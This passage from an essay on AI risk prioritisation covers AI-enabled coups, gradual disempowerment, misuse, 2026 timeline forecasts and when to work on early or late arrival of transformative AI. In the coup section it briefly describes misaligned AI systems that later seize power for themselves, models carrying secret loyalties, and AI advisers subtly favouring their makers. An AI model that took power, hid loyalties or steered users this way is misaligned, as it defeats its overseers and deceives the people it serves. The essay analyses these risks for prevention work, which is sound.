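Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say AI could enable a coup whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, the systems can be loyal to a few people. If it fails without anyone noticing, someone may stage a coup with systems that later take power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment is likely to deter a plotter. Alignment therefore mostly determines who ends up in control after a coup, and it makes the AI systems more dependable for staging one.

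A coup of this kind could also last much longer than earlier ones. The new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI, strikes would have little effect, and the AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler's death. If the coup happened in the country that leads in AI, the ruler might come to dominate the rest of the world.

Forethought also thinks the risk of extreme power concentration is greater if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 than if that happens by 2035. It gives this as the main reason that futures without takeover are worth less in the earlier case.

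### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that, through ordinary trends and incentives, people could slowly lose influence over the systems that run society, and with it control of their future. This could happen without a hostile AI system, a plot or any single leap in capability.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes one way power could become dangerously concentrated even if alignment succeeds. Democratic governments serve their citizens partly because healthy, contented people work harder, pay more taxes and are less likely to rebel. If AI does most of the work, a few AI companies may pay most of the taxes. Governments would then have more reason to serve those companies and less to serve citizens. Elections would continue, but events may move too fast for a vote every few years to matter much. Citizens might also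 rely on AI advisers that subtly favor the companies that built them.

Every AI system in this scenario might be perfectly aligned with its owner. A company automates its offices to save money, a ministry does the same to improve its services, and each decision looks reasonable on its own. There is no coup to resist, and by the time people notice what they have lost, their labor may no longer be needed, so withholding it would give them no leverage.

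According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of this kind assume that AI progress continues without interruption. This may be a weakness, because chip factories and data centers depend on stable governments and working economies. If AI erodes those, it may also slow its own development. Society could then break down before people permanently lose control, which would be terrible but might leave them a chance to recover.

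Gradual disempowerment is probably harder to work on than coups. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing it will take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society. Work on preventing coups can start with something much smaller, such as a test for secret loyalties in AI models.

### Misuse by outsiders

A terrorist or criminal can misuse AI without controlling a government or an AI company. An attacker who wants to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon has to know what to do, obtain the materials, produce the weapon and spread it, all without getting caught. AI mainly makes the first step easier and can help with planning the others. Aligning AI with the user's intentions makes this worse, so developers train models to refuse requests for this kind of help.

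The researcher at OpenAI and Harvard thinks lack of knowledge holds attackers back most in the case of bioweapons, since many might be able to get the materials and equipment. Models that anyone can download keep improving, so refusals by the leading companies' models will only delay attackers. Society should use the delay to detect outbreaks earlier, develop vaccines faster and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also help against natural pandemics.

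The same researcher expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, which has drawn attention since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026. If writing code becomes almost free, companies will no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and a small hospital could afford an AI security team that works around the clock. The researcher concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, so there could be a few bad years even if the long-run forecast is right.

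Misuse offers more leverage than coups or gradual disempowerment in one respect, because defenders can learn from attacks that fall short of catastrophe. But companies and governments already pay attention to misuse for ordinary commercial and security reasons, so another person's work on its better-known parts adds less.

### Can anyone solve these problems in time?

Forethought admits that if its case for work on F fails, the reason is probably tractability. Some people will oppose the work out of self-interest. A single company can invest in alignment research, but rules on matters such as the ownership of resources in space need agreement among many governments. Some of the problems will arise only after AI has become very capable, when AI systems can do much of the work themselves.

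The reply assumes logarithmic returns to effort. If doubling the effort solves a tenth of a typical problem, it solves a hundredth of a problem that is ten times less tractable. Solving a tenth of the harder problem would then take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present effort. Forethought thinks that problems this resistant are usually ones that nobody has any idea how to approach, which isn't true of coups. It also points out that work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, and that its own staff were skeptical. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people remember the fields that became tractable better than the ones that didn't.

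Dickens (2025) raises a more pointed objection in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*. Post-alignment problems are the dangers that remain once alignment is solved, such as misuse, mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, and permanent moral mistakes. Dickens notes that some comparable philosophical questions have seen "depressingly little progress in 300 years" and doubts that ten more years will be enough. There are also several such problems, and failing at any one of them could be catastrophic.

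The arithmetic partly supports him. If there are four independent problems, each with a 70% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all four is 24%. Raising one of the four chances to 80% increases this to 27%, while raising all of them to 73% increases it to 28%, so here a small improvement on every problem helps more than a large one on a single problem.

Dickens's objection is much stronger for moral philosophy than for coups. Nobody needs to settle a 300-year-old philosophical question to audit a model for secret loyalties, or to pass a law that makes an army buy its AI systems from several suppliers. Lawmakers would have to pass that law, but they need research to know what to write in it. One commenter who researches power concentration wants a global pause but doesn't know how to help bring it about, while they do know what to do about concentration. That is a good reason for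 that person to do the research, even if campaigning for a pause would be better on average.

Another commenter thinks AI will solve these problems if people can solve them. Dickens doubts that anyone can train AI to do good philosophy, because people can't reliably judge the results. Experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but it's less clear that they can tell whether he is better than Hume. Waiting for AI to help with concentrated power is also risky, because the people who control the best systems may benefit from that concentration.

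### Work that makes another danger worse

Some protections against a coup give more people access to powerful AI, including its dangerous capabilities. Measures against misuse often restrict access. If one company or government controls the best systems, terrorists can't easily use them, and there is less pressure to race and cut corners on safety. But that company or government is then in a good position to seize power.

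80,000 Hours lists other ways that work on concentrated power could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or convince them that they have to do it before a rival does. Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to stage a coup but easier for an official. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but partly for these reasons it advises most people to keep it in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

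Measures against misaligned AI can conflict with measures against misuse or concentrated power, but not all of them do. Audits that look for hidden goals help against both secret loyalties and misaligned AI. Good security protects a model from thieves, and it can also stop executives from tampering with the model if the company designs the security to bind them too. Where general access would be dangerous, a company can give several trusted parties, such as legislators and independent auditors, access to its best systems. Someone unsure which danger is greater should start with measures like these, since they are unlikely to make the other danger worse.

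People disagree about whether AI systems should refuse to help with a coup. Forethought wants developers to train systems to follow the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. A researcher at OpenAI and Harvard thinks relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail", because a model in a secret military facility has little information about events outside and governments will want systems that rarely refuse. The researcher would rather use AI to monitor officials, and give legislators, courts and the press access to strong models of their own. Both approaches could be useful, but monitoring doesn't depend on the plotter's own system refusing.

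### Would a halt cover both dangers?

The reader who called takeover the default outcome also argued that if the only way to prevent takeover is to stop people from building superintelligence, stopping them would prevent most of the other problems too, making separate work on them redundant. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists four sources of catastrophe: loss of control, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. More capable AI could worsen all four, so a halt might reduce them together. In the two-factor model, a halt that raised each factor by a tenth would make the future 21% more valuable, compared with 10% for a project that raised only one by the same amount.

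Dickens also thinks a pause is the best answer, though he has doubts about whether it's achievable. He sees the case for a pause as stronger for post-alignment problems than for alignment in one respect, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment and mostly ignore the rest. But he also sees it as weaker because most people care little about problems such as wild animal suffering, so extra time might not lead them to a solution, and an aligned superintelligence might do better.

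A halt to superintelligence could still come too late to prevent concentrated power. Systems that match the best human experts might be able to replace an army or a civil service, and a ban that covers only more capable systems would leave them legal. Preventing AI-enabled coups this way would mean stopping development sooner, which fewer governments would accept. A halt also would not prevent misuse of models that people have already downloaded.

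A researcher at OpenAI and Harvard wants governments to consider a verified pause in AI development, but warns that enforcing it with very intrusive inspections could concentrate power. The researcher also warns that inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities work, and that a pause might lock in the companies that already lead. The ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* partly addresses these problems by requiring companies to make their research fully transparent and by spreading the benefits of AI widely. A halt that left one agency in sole control of the most capable systems would protect people from an AI takeover but make a takeover by humans easier.

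## Futures in which transformative AI arrives slowly

Transformative AI could arrive late because governments slow its development, as the AI Futures Project recommends, or because it is harder to build than many people in the field expect. People discount late arrival partly because they think it's unlikely, and partly because they think their own work would do less good if it happened. Evidence from the autumn of 2026 makes late arrival look less likely, but it hardly bears on whether their work would do less good in that case.

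### Forecasts up to August 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, and in his essay for Forethought he gave an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Greenblatt forecasts the full automation of AI research, which could come well before transformative AI. Earlier in 2026, he put the chance of full automation at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

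Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why he raised his estimate for the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Thomas Kwa of METR used a model with only eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when AI would reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assumed that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

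| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
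| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |

These forecasters agree more than their medians suggest. Ord divided Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by US presidential term, which gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to arrival after January 2037. So one of the best-known forecasters of early arrival still gave about a one-in-four chance to a future that most of the field's plans don't account for.

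Forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do almost all remote jobs was 2027 a few years ago, and he moved it slightly later before these revisions.

### The evidence from November 2026

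The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

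In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Unless people deliberately slow development, all six authors now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

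Others reacted similarly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

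More evidence came from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in its first stage of training. Pachocki (2026) published this record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that companies use loss to set shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

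Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

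Two forum writers think the speed-ups could be one-off events. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ideas at once. If so, loss should start falling more slowly once the company has caught up. In a later comment on METR's report, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed just once. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's followed in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's jump was a delayed version of OpenAI's and need not have come from AI coding tools.

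But nostalgebraist's explanation isn't enough to make late arrival likely. It implies that Anthropic's progress will stay at its new speed, and when Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace in a straight line, they still got a Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2027. Someone who expects a late arrival also has to think that the recent pace will drop, that these extrapolations underestimate how much progress is needed, or that automating AI research won't quickly transform the world.

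Suppose someone is 70% confident that AI research has begun to speed itself up, and in that case gives a 5% chance to transformative AI arriving after 2038. If it hasn't, they use Ord's median of 2038, which gives a 50% chance. Their overall chance of arrival after 2038 is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%. Of those 18.5 points, 15 come from the case where research hasn't begun to speed itself up and people have misread the recent evidence. If this person works on late arrival, they should mostly prepare for a world where progress slowed after 2026 and many people concluded that the warnings had been a false alarm.

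### Capable AI in slow institutions

AI could transform society slowly even if it is highly capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether trials could be made faster too. People who believe in rapid transformation tend to ignore such bottlenecks, and defenders of existing institutions tend to point to them without asking whether they can be reduced.

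They also doubt that AI is close to automating AI research. AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but they see a widening gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Ord expects a delay for a related reason. He told Wiblin that a newly trained superintelligent system would be like an exceptionally bright graduate, suited to an entry-level job in any field but without the experience to run Apple. Learning a senior job could take it from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies could pool what they learn, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

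Slow institutions are a good reason to expect more time for problems such as unemployment, but a weaker reason to expect more time for alignment. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, whereas a hospital must wait for regulators to approve a new drug, and METR found the acceleration inside such a company. A misaligned system that hacks its way to power doesn't depend on government adoption either. It might still need practical experience, as Ord's graduate does, but that delay could be as short as six months, which is little to base plans on.

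Kapoor and colleagues think resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, is the most neglected defense and should become central. If highly capable models are widely available for years before institutions adapt, people can spend those years strengthening their defenses, but attackers can also use the models during that time.

### Greenblatt's case for early arrival

Greenblatt thinks most people in AI safety should focus on early arrival even though it may not happen, and gives four reasons why work there has more leverage. Two of them, neglectedness and the ease of planning for a world that has changed less, are also reasons for tlevin's multipliers. His other two reasons are that early futures are riskier, which makes most work more valuable, and that people think better about concrete, nearby situations than about distant ones.

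Crowding is the best-supported of these reasons to prioritize early arrival, since governments will almost certainly employ more people on AI risk in 2040 than they do now. On the S-curve, extra risk raises leverage only until the risk reaches 50%, so someone who already thinks early arrival would probably end in disaster can't use the extra risk as a reason to work on it.

The near future is probably easier to plan for, but it isn't easy to predict. A group of forecasters that gave Anthropic's speed-up less than a 4% chance in August was revising its forecasts to account for it in November. People know which companies and politicians matter today, which helps if transformative AI arrives within two years, but they know much less about what those companies' systems will be able to do.

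Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. One reader objected that AI companies use the same belief, that powerful AI could come soon, to justify racing ahead. The counterargument Greenblatt finds most convincing is that much of the field's work should go toward improving futures without AI takeover, and that such work has more leverage when AI arrives late. He currently disagrees with both claims but is very unsure.

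### What success would be worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill examined that counterargument in Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines. They compared three scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, a leading American company will very likely develop it first, progress will be sudden, and there will be no binding international agreements. If it arrives around 2035, the leader will probably still be American, but today's leading companies may have lost their place, perhaps after a slump in AI. If it arrives around 2045, the US and China are about equally likely to lead, AI will have been part of the economy for years, and progress after automation will be slower.

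For each scenario, Taylor and MacAskill estimated how good the future would be if there is no AI takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on things going well at the earlier steps.

| Chance of (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme power concentration | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
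| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between groups | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Extreme power concentration here means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, so the 0.14 in the note looks like a mistake, but 2035 still ranks first. MacAskill's figures are much lower mainly because he sets a higher bar for good enough values, which doesn't affect the comparison between dates.

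These values show how much more risk a person must be able to remove in one scenario to justify choosing it over another. Let r₂₀₂₇ and r₂₀₃₅ be the amounts by which a person could cut the risk of AI takeover in those two scenarios. The earlier one offers more leverage if:

r₂₀₂₇ × 0.21 > r₂₀₃₅ × 0.27

r₂₀₂₇ / r₂₀₃₅ > 0.27 / 0.21 ≈ 1.29

By Taylor's numbers, a person needs to remove at least 29% more risk in the 2027 scenario. By MacAskill's, they need to remove 54% more (0.068 / 0.044 ≈ 1.54). To prefer 2045 to 2035, they would have to remove 58% more risk in the 2045 scenario by MacAskill's numbers, or 93% more by Taylor's.

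The note leaves out how likely each scenario is, but readers can account for this by multiplying the threshold by the odds of the 2035 scenario relative to the 2027 one. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely should choose 2027 only if they could remove about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk there. Someone persuaded by the November evidence that 2027 is twice as likely should choose it even if they could remove only 65% to 77% as much risk there.

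The risk of extreme power concentration remains high in the late scenario because its main source shifts from the US to China. Taylor assumes that if China gains a decisive lead in AI, one large enough to dominate other countries, it has a 50% chance of falling under the control of a few people. For the US, that chance is 22% in the 2027 scenario and 7% in the 2045 one. Taylor gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive lead in 2027 and China 10%, so the US accounts for about 19 percentage points of risk and China for 5. In 2045, China has a 50% chance of such a lead and accounts for 25 points, while the US accounts for fewer than 3.

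Taylor and MacAskill both rank 2035 first, but their agreement is less reassuring because they worked on the numbers together and put 2045 behind 2035 for different reasons. Taylor expects more failures of reflection by 2045, such as AI-driven propaganda that changes people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. MacAskill mostly expects that fewer people with good enough values will hold power.

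Changing a single guess could also remove 2035's lead. If Taylor's chance of avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining in 2027 were 65% instead of 50%, the 2027 and 2035 scenarios would be worth about the same. Raising MacAskill's 2027 figure for good values from 16% to 25% would have the same effect. Taylor and MacAskill describe several of these numbers as "illegible guesses" and warn that the ranking could easily flip. They at first suspected that later was better, because early futures seemed so chaotic, and hadn't fully appreciated how much a Chinese lead would matter.

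Their advice depends on the kind of work and the resources a person has.

| Work | Resource | Arrival date with the most leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of AI takeover | Experienced people who can start now | Closer to 2027 |
| Reducing the risk of AI takeover | Money | Closer to 2035 |
| Improving futures without AI takeover | Either | More than ten years away, tentatively 2045 |

Work on improving the future can reasonably focus on late-arriving AI, even though that scenario has the lowest value, because trajectory impact also depends on the chance of avoiding takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think that chance is higher if AI arrives late. They aren't sure whether the improvements people could achieve would be larger or smaller. There would be more money and better ideas, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over a government project, or a Chinese one,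 than it has over today's American companies.

### What would be different by 2035

In 2017, nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, there were no large language models. He expects as much to change in the next nine years. By then, a financial bubble may have burst and put today's leading AI companies out of business. US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips could leave China ahead by 2035, because it will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. Unemployment may have reached double digits, and governments might then consider policies that no politician would propose today.

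Ord also worries that people who warn about AI will have lost credibility because their warnings seemed to be false alarms. In his essay for Forethought, he expected some of this in 2027, since many people had read the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The group's November forecast adds to this risk. If 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the group will be less persuasive in a future where it still has years to persuade people. This is a good reason to state the chance of being wrong along with a forecast, though not a reason to hide an honest forecast. Someone who plans only for early arrival has no reason to care about this loss of credibility, because it doesn't happen in any future they are planning for.

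Ord therefore suggests spending less time on AI news, relying less on the details of today's companies and technology, and refusing to compromise one's values to please whoever is in power now. He told Wiblin that a European alternative to the leading AI projects would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away but could be the most important project if it is ten years away. Forethought similarly favors building up AI safety research in China and supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may hold senior offices by the time transformative AI arrives.

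Late arrival would also give governments time to find new ways to check that other countries are keeping an AI agreement. During the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was giving up bombers. Eventually someone thought of sawing them in half on the runway, where spy planes could see the pieces. Ord thinks many people who dismiss a verifiable deal on AI have spent less than a day thinking about it.

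How to prepare for late arrival also depends on the reason for the delay. If AI is hard to build, investors may lose interest and companies may fail. If governments have paused it, the leading companies may survive and chips may pile up, leaving many developers just below the permitted limit and ready to race when the pause ends. A plan that relies on a smaller, calmer industry could then fail badly.

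### Hedging and betting

Ord thinks everyone should hedge against early arrival by working on it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people in the field are instead betting on early arrival, because he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. That impression can't show how people actually spend their time. If he is right, the field is neglecting projects that take years to produce results.

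In the spring he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. On that estimate, a five-year project, such as a book, keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He acknowledges that direct work is more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that when a person's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after considering them.

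The November evidence weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. Suppose a five-year project would do three times as much good as a quick one if it finished in time, and none otherwise. The long project is better if the chance of transformative AI within five years is below two-thirds, or below about 53% if quick work also gets the corrected leverage multiplier of 1.4. With that multiplier, the long project is clearly better on Ord's estimate and slightly better on Greenblatt's 50% for full automation of AI research. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's new forecast, and expects automated research to transform the world within a year or two, should choose the quick project.

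## Whether better-equipped later researchers make present work redundant

If transformative AI is 20 years away, the people working on its risks in the 2040s will probably outnumber today's, know far more about the systems they face, and have capable AI to help them. Many people in the field conclude that work on late arrival can wait. They reason that only people working now can do anything about early arrival, and that these people can switch to late arrival once the early dates have passed, having lost little.

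People often say that working on early arrival first has option value, because a researcher can switch to late arrival afterwards but can't do the reverse. This asymmetry is real, but it doesn't settle which to work on first. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving in five years and otherwise arrives in ten. A researcher who works on early arrival for five years and then switches achieves 0.3 × E + 0.7 × L₂ in expectation, where E is what the first five years do for early arrival and L₂ is what the next five do for late arrival. A researcher who works on late arrival throughout achieves 0.7 × (L₁ + L₂), where L₁ is what the first five years do for late arrival. L₂ contributes equally to both sums, so working on early arrival first is better only if 0.3 × E is larger than 0.7 × L₁.

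If L₁ is as large as E, working on late arrival from the start is better. Waiting therefore makes sense only if L₁ is small, meaning later researchers would do almost as well without help from present work.

### A fixed staff of 500

A toy case from a 2023 forum post shows one reason L₁ might be small. AI arrives in either 10 or 20 years, with equal odds, and only 500 people will ever work on its risks. If half of them prepare for each date during the first decade, early arrival gets 2,500 person-years of work. Late arrival gets the same amount in the first decade and another 5,000 in the second, when all 500 work on it, so it gets three times as much effort despite being no more likely. Both scenarios get equal effort only if all 500 people spend the first decade on early arrival.

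An equal split is also best if returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally hard. At other odds, the share of the staff's 10,000 person-years over 20 years that goes to early arrival should equal its probability. If early arrival has a 20% chance, it should get 2,000 person-years, or 40% of the first decade's work.

A growing workforce strengthens the case for waiting. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown 10–25% a year and thinks a similar pace could plausibly continue for another 10 to 20 years. The table starts with a staff of 500, which then grows.

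| Yearly growth | Person-years, first decade | Person-years, second decade | Chance of early arrival above which it should get the whole first decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 20,700 | 28% |
| 25% | 16,600 | 154,800 | 10% |

With 25% growth, someone who gives early arrival only a 10% chance should still leave all work on late arrival to the second decade. This assumes that the growth does not depend on what people do now, and that a person-year in the 2040s is at least as useful for late arrival as one today.

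Past growth in funding does not guarantee future growth. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which argues for spending more now, estimated that effective altruism's funding grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. It listed the FTX Foundation among the important funders, but FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

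Uncertainty about growth also makes present work more valuable than the average forecast suggests. Suppose the effort on late arrival has an 80% chance of being ten times the effort on early arrival, and a 20% chance of being the same size. A person-year on late arrival then achieves 10% as much as one on early arrival if the field grows and just as much if it doesn't, which averages 28%. Using the average effort, which is 8.2 times as large, would give only 12%. Most of the 28% comes from the chance that the field doesn't grow.

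### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. His direct-value model assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later:

value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total effort on later ÷ total effort on soon)

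Relevance measures how well people can aim today's work at each period. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work on AI arriving soon was worth about three times as much as one on AI arriving later, even though the researchers thought early arrival far less likely.

Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes instead that work attracts more work. If a field grows by 10% a year and newcomers join in proportion to the people already there, one extra recruit leads to 2.6 extra people after ten years. The field is also 2.6 times as large by then, so the recruit has added the same percentage to it as at the start. With logarithmic returns, that percentage is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Crowding then no longer favors early arrival, and the comparison depends on how much work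 people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on later arrival. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on later arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival.

He built the models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them. The estimates varied so much that, in the direct-value model, multiplying the lowest gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153.

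These estimates are also 11 years old. With even odds in place of 0.22, and nothing else changed, the models would give ratios of 15 and 3, both in favor of early arrival. But the balance of past work has probably changed too. If people have now done three times as much work on early arrival as on late arrival, the growth model gives 0.33, so building a field for late arrival is worth three times as much as building one for early arrival. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt guessed that fear of looking silly would keep people from working on early arrival, but Ord now suspects that the field is betting on early arrival.

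### Pricing a result that someone would repeat

Even if later researchers would repeat a piece of work, doing it now isn't necessarily worthless. Let V be the good a result does if it exists when people need it. Let q be the chance that someone else would produce it in time anyway. In that case, having it sooner still has some benefit, because others can build on it and the person who would have repeated it can do something else. Let s be that benefit as a share of V. Then:

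value of doing it now = V × ((1 − q) + q × s)

The guesses in this table are only illustrations.

| Project | Chance of repetition (q) | Benefit of having it sooner (s) | Share of V that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a training method to score well on an existing test | 95% | 0.05 | 10% |
| Working out what a test of honesty should measure | 60% | 0.3 | 58% |
| Starting a program that trains safety researchers | 50% | 0.6 | 80% |

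Let q be the probability that later researchers would do a project anyway, and s the share of its value that would remain if they did. People who say that later researchers will handle it are assuming that q is 1 and s is 0 for every project. The share of its value a project must keep to be the better choice depends on how likely its scenario is. If advanced AI is twice as likely to arrive late as early, and a project for early arrival would keep its full value, an otherwise equally valuable project for late arrival must keep more than half. When s is 0.1, that requires q to be below about 56%.

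The calculation so far assumes that the result will still be relevant. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people are nearsighted about distant threats and can't see them clearly enough to know what work will help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, duplicate what others would have done anyway, or take far longer than it would with later tools. The variables q and s already account for the last two possibilities, so applying the formula and then taking off another 90% counts them twice.

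### Work that has to start early

Ord's essay didn't recommend waiting, because he also saw reasons to do some work early. The sooner a field heading in the wrong direction is corrected, the less effort it wastes. A person who learns a skill early uses it for longer. Recruitment compounds, and he thought an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred hours of work later. He guessed that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much now as later.

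A hundred hours of later work are worth less than a hundred hours of work now. Under the growth model, if an hour of recruitment adds a hundred later hours while the field also grows a hundredfold, those added hours are together worth only as much as the original hour would have been in the smaller field. Recruitment is a hundred times as valuable as direct work only if it brings in people much faster than the field grows by itself.

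Ord was least sure about *serial depth*, the need to finish one stage of a task before starting the next. Business examples suggested to him that such work needs a head start of only a couple of years, but some work on AI may need much more. A system of international inspections needs an agreement, then trained inspectors, then several years of practice in which both sides learn to trust the results. If each stage takes four years and transformative AI arrives in 2045, the process has to begin by 2033. A field ten times as large in 2040 couldn't make up for a late start.

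Another reason to start work on norms and institutions early is that opposition grows. A rule that stops any single company or official from controlling the most capable AI systems is easier to pass before somebody has that control. Later researchers might know much better what the rule should say but have less chance of getting it adopted.

Training is also hard to postpone, because newcomers learn from experienced people. A field that waits to train people until it needs them will have few teachers, and those few will be busy. Forethought argues more generally that deferring all work on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late has downsides.

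In 2014, the median date surveyed experts gave for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of work on direction, skills and growth, with more direct research in the decades after that. He allowed some early research where it would show whether a risk was credible or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics. The formula implies roughly the same for someone working on late arrival today, since Ord's exceptions are cases where the research has effects that repeating it later wouldn't have.

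### Whether AI will do the research

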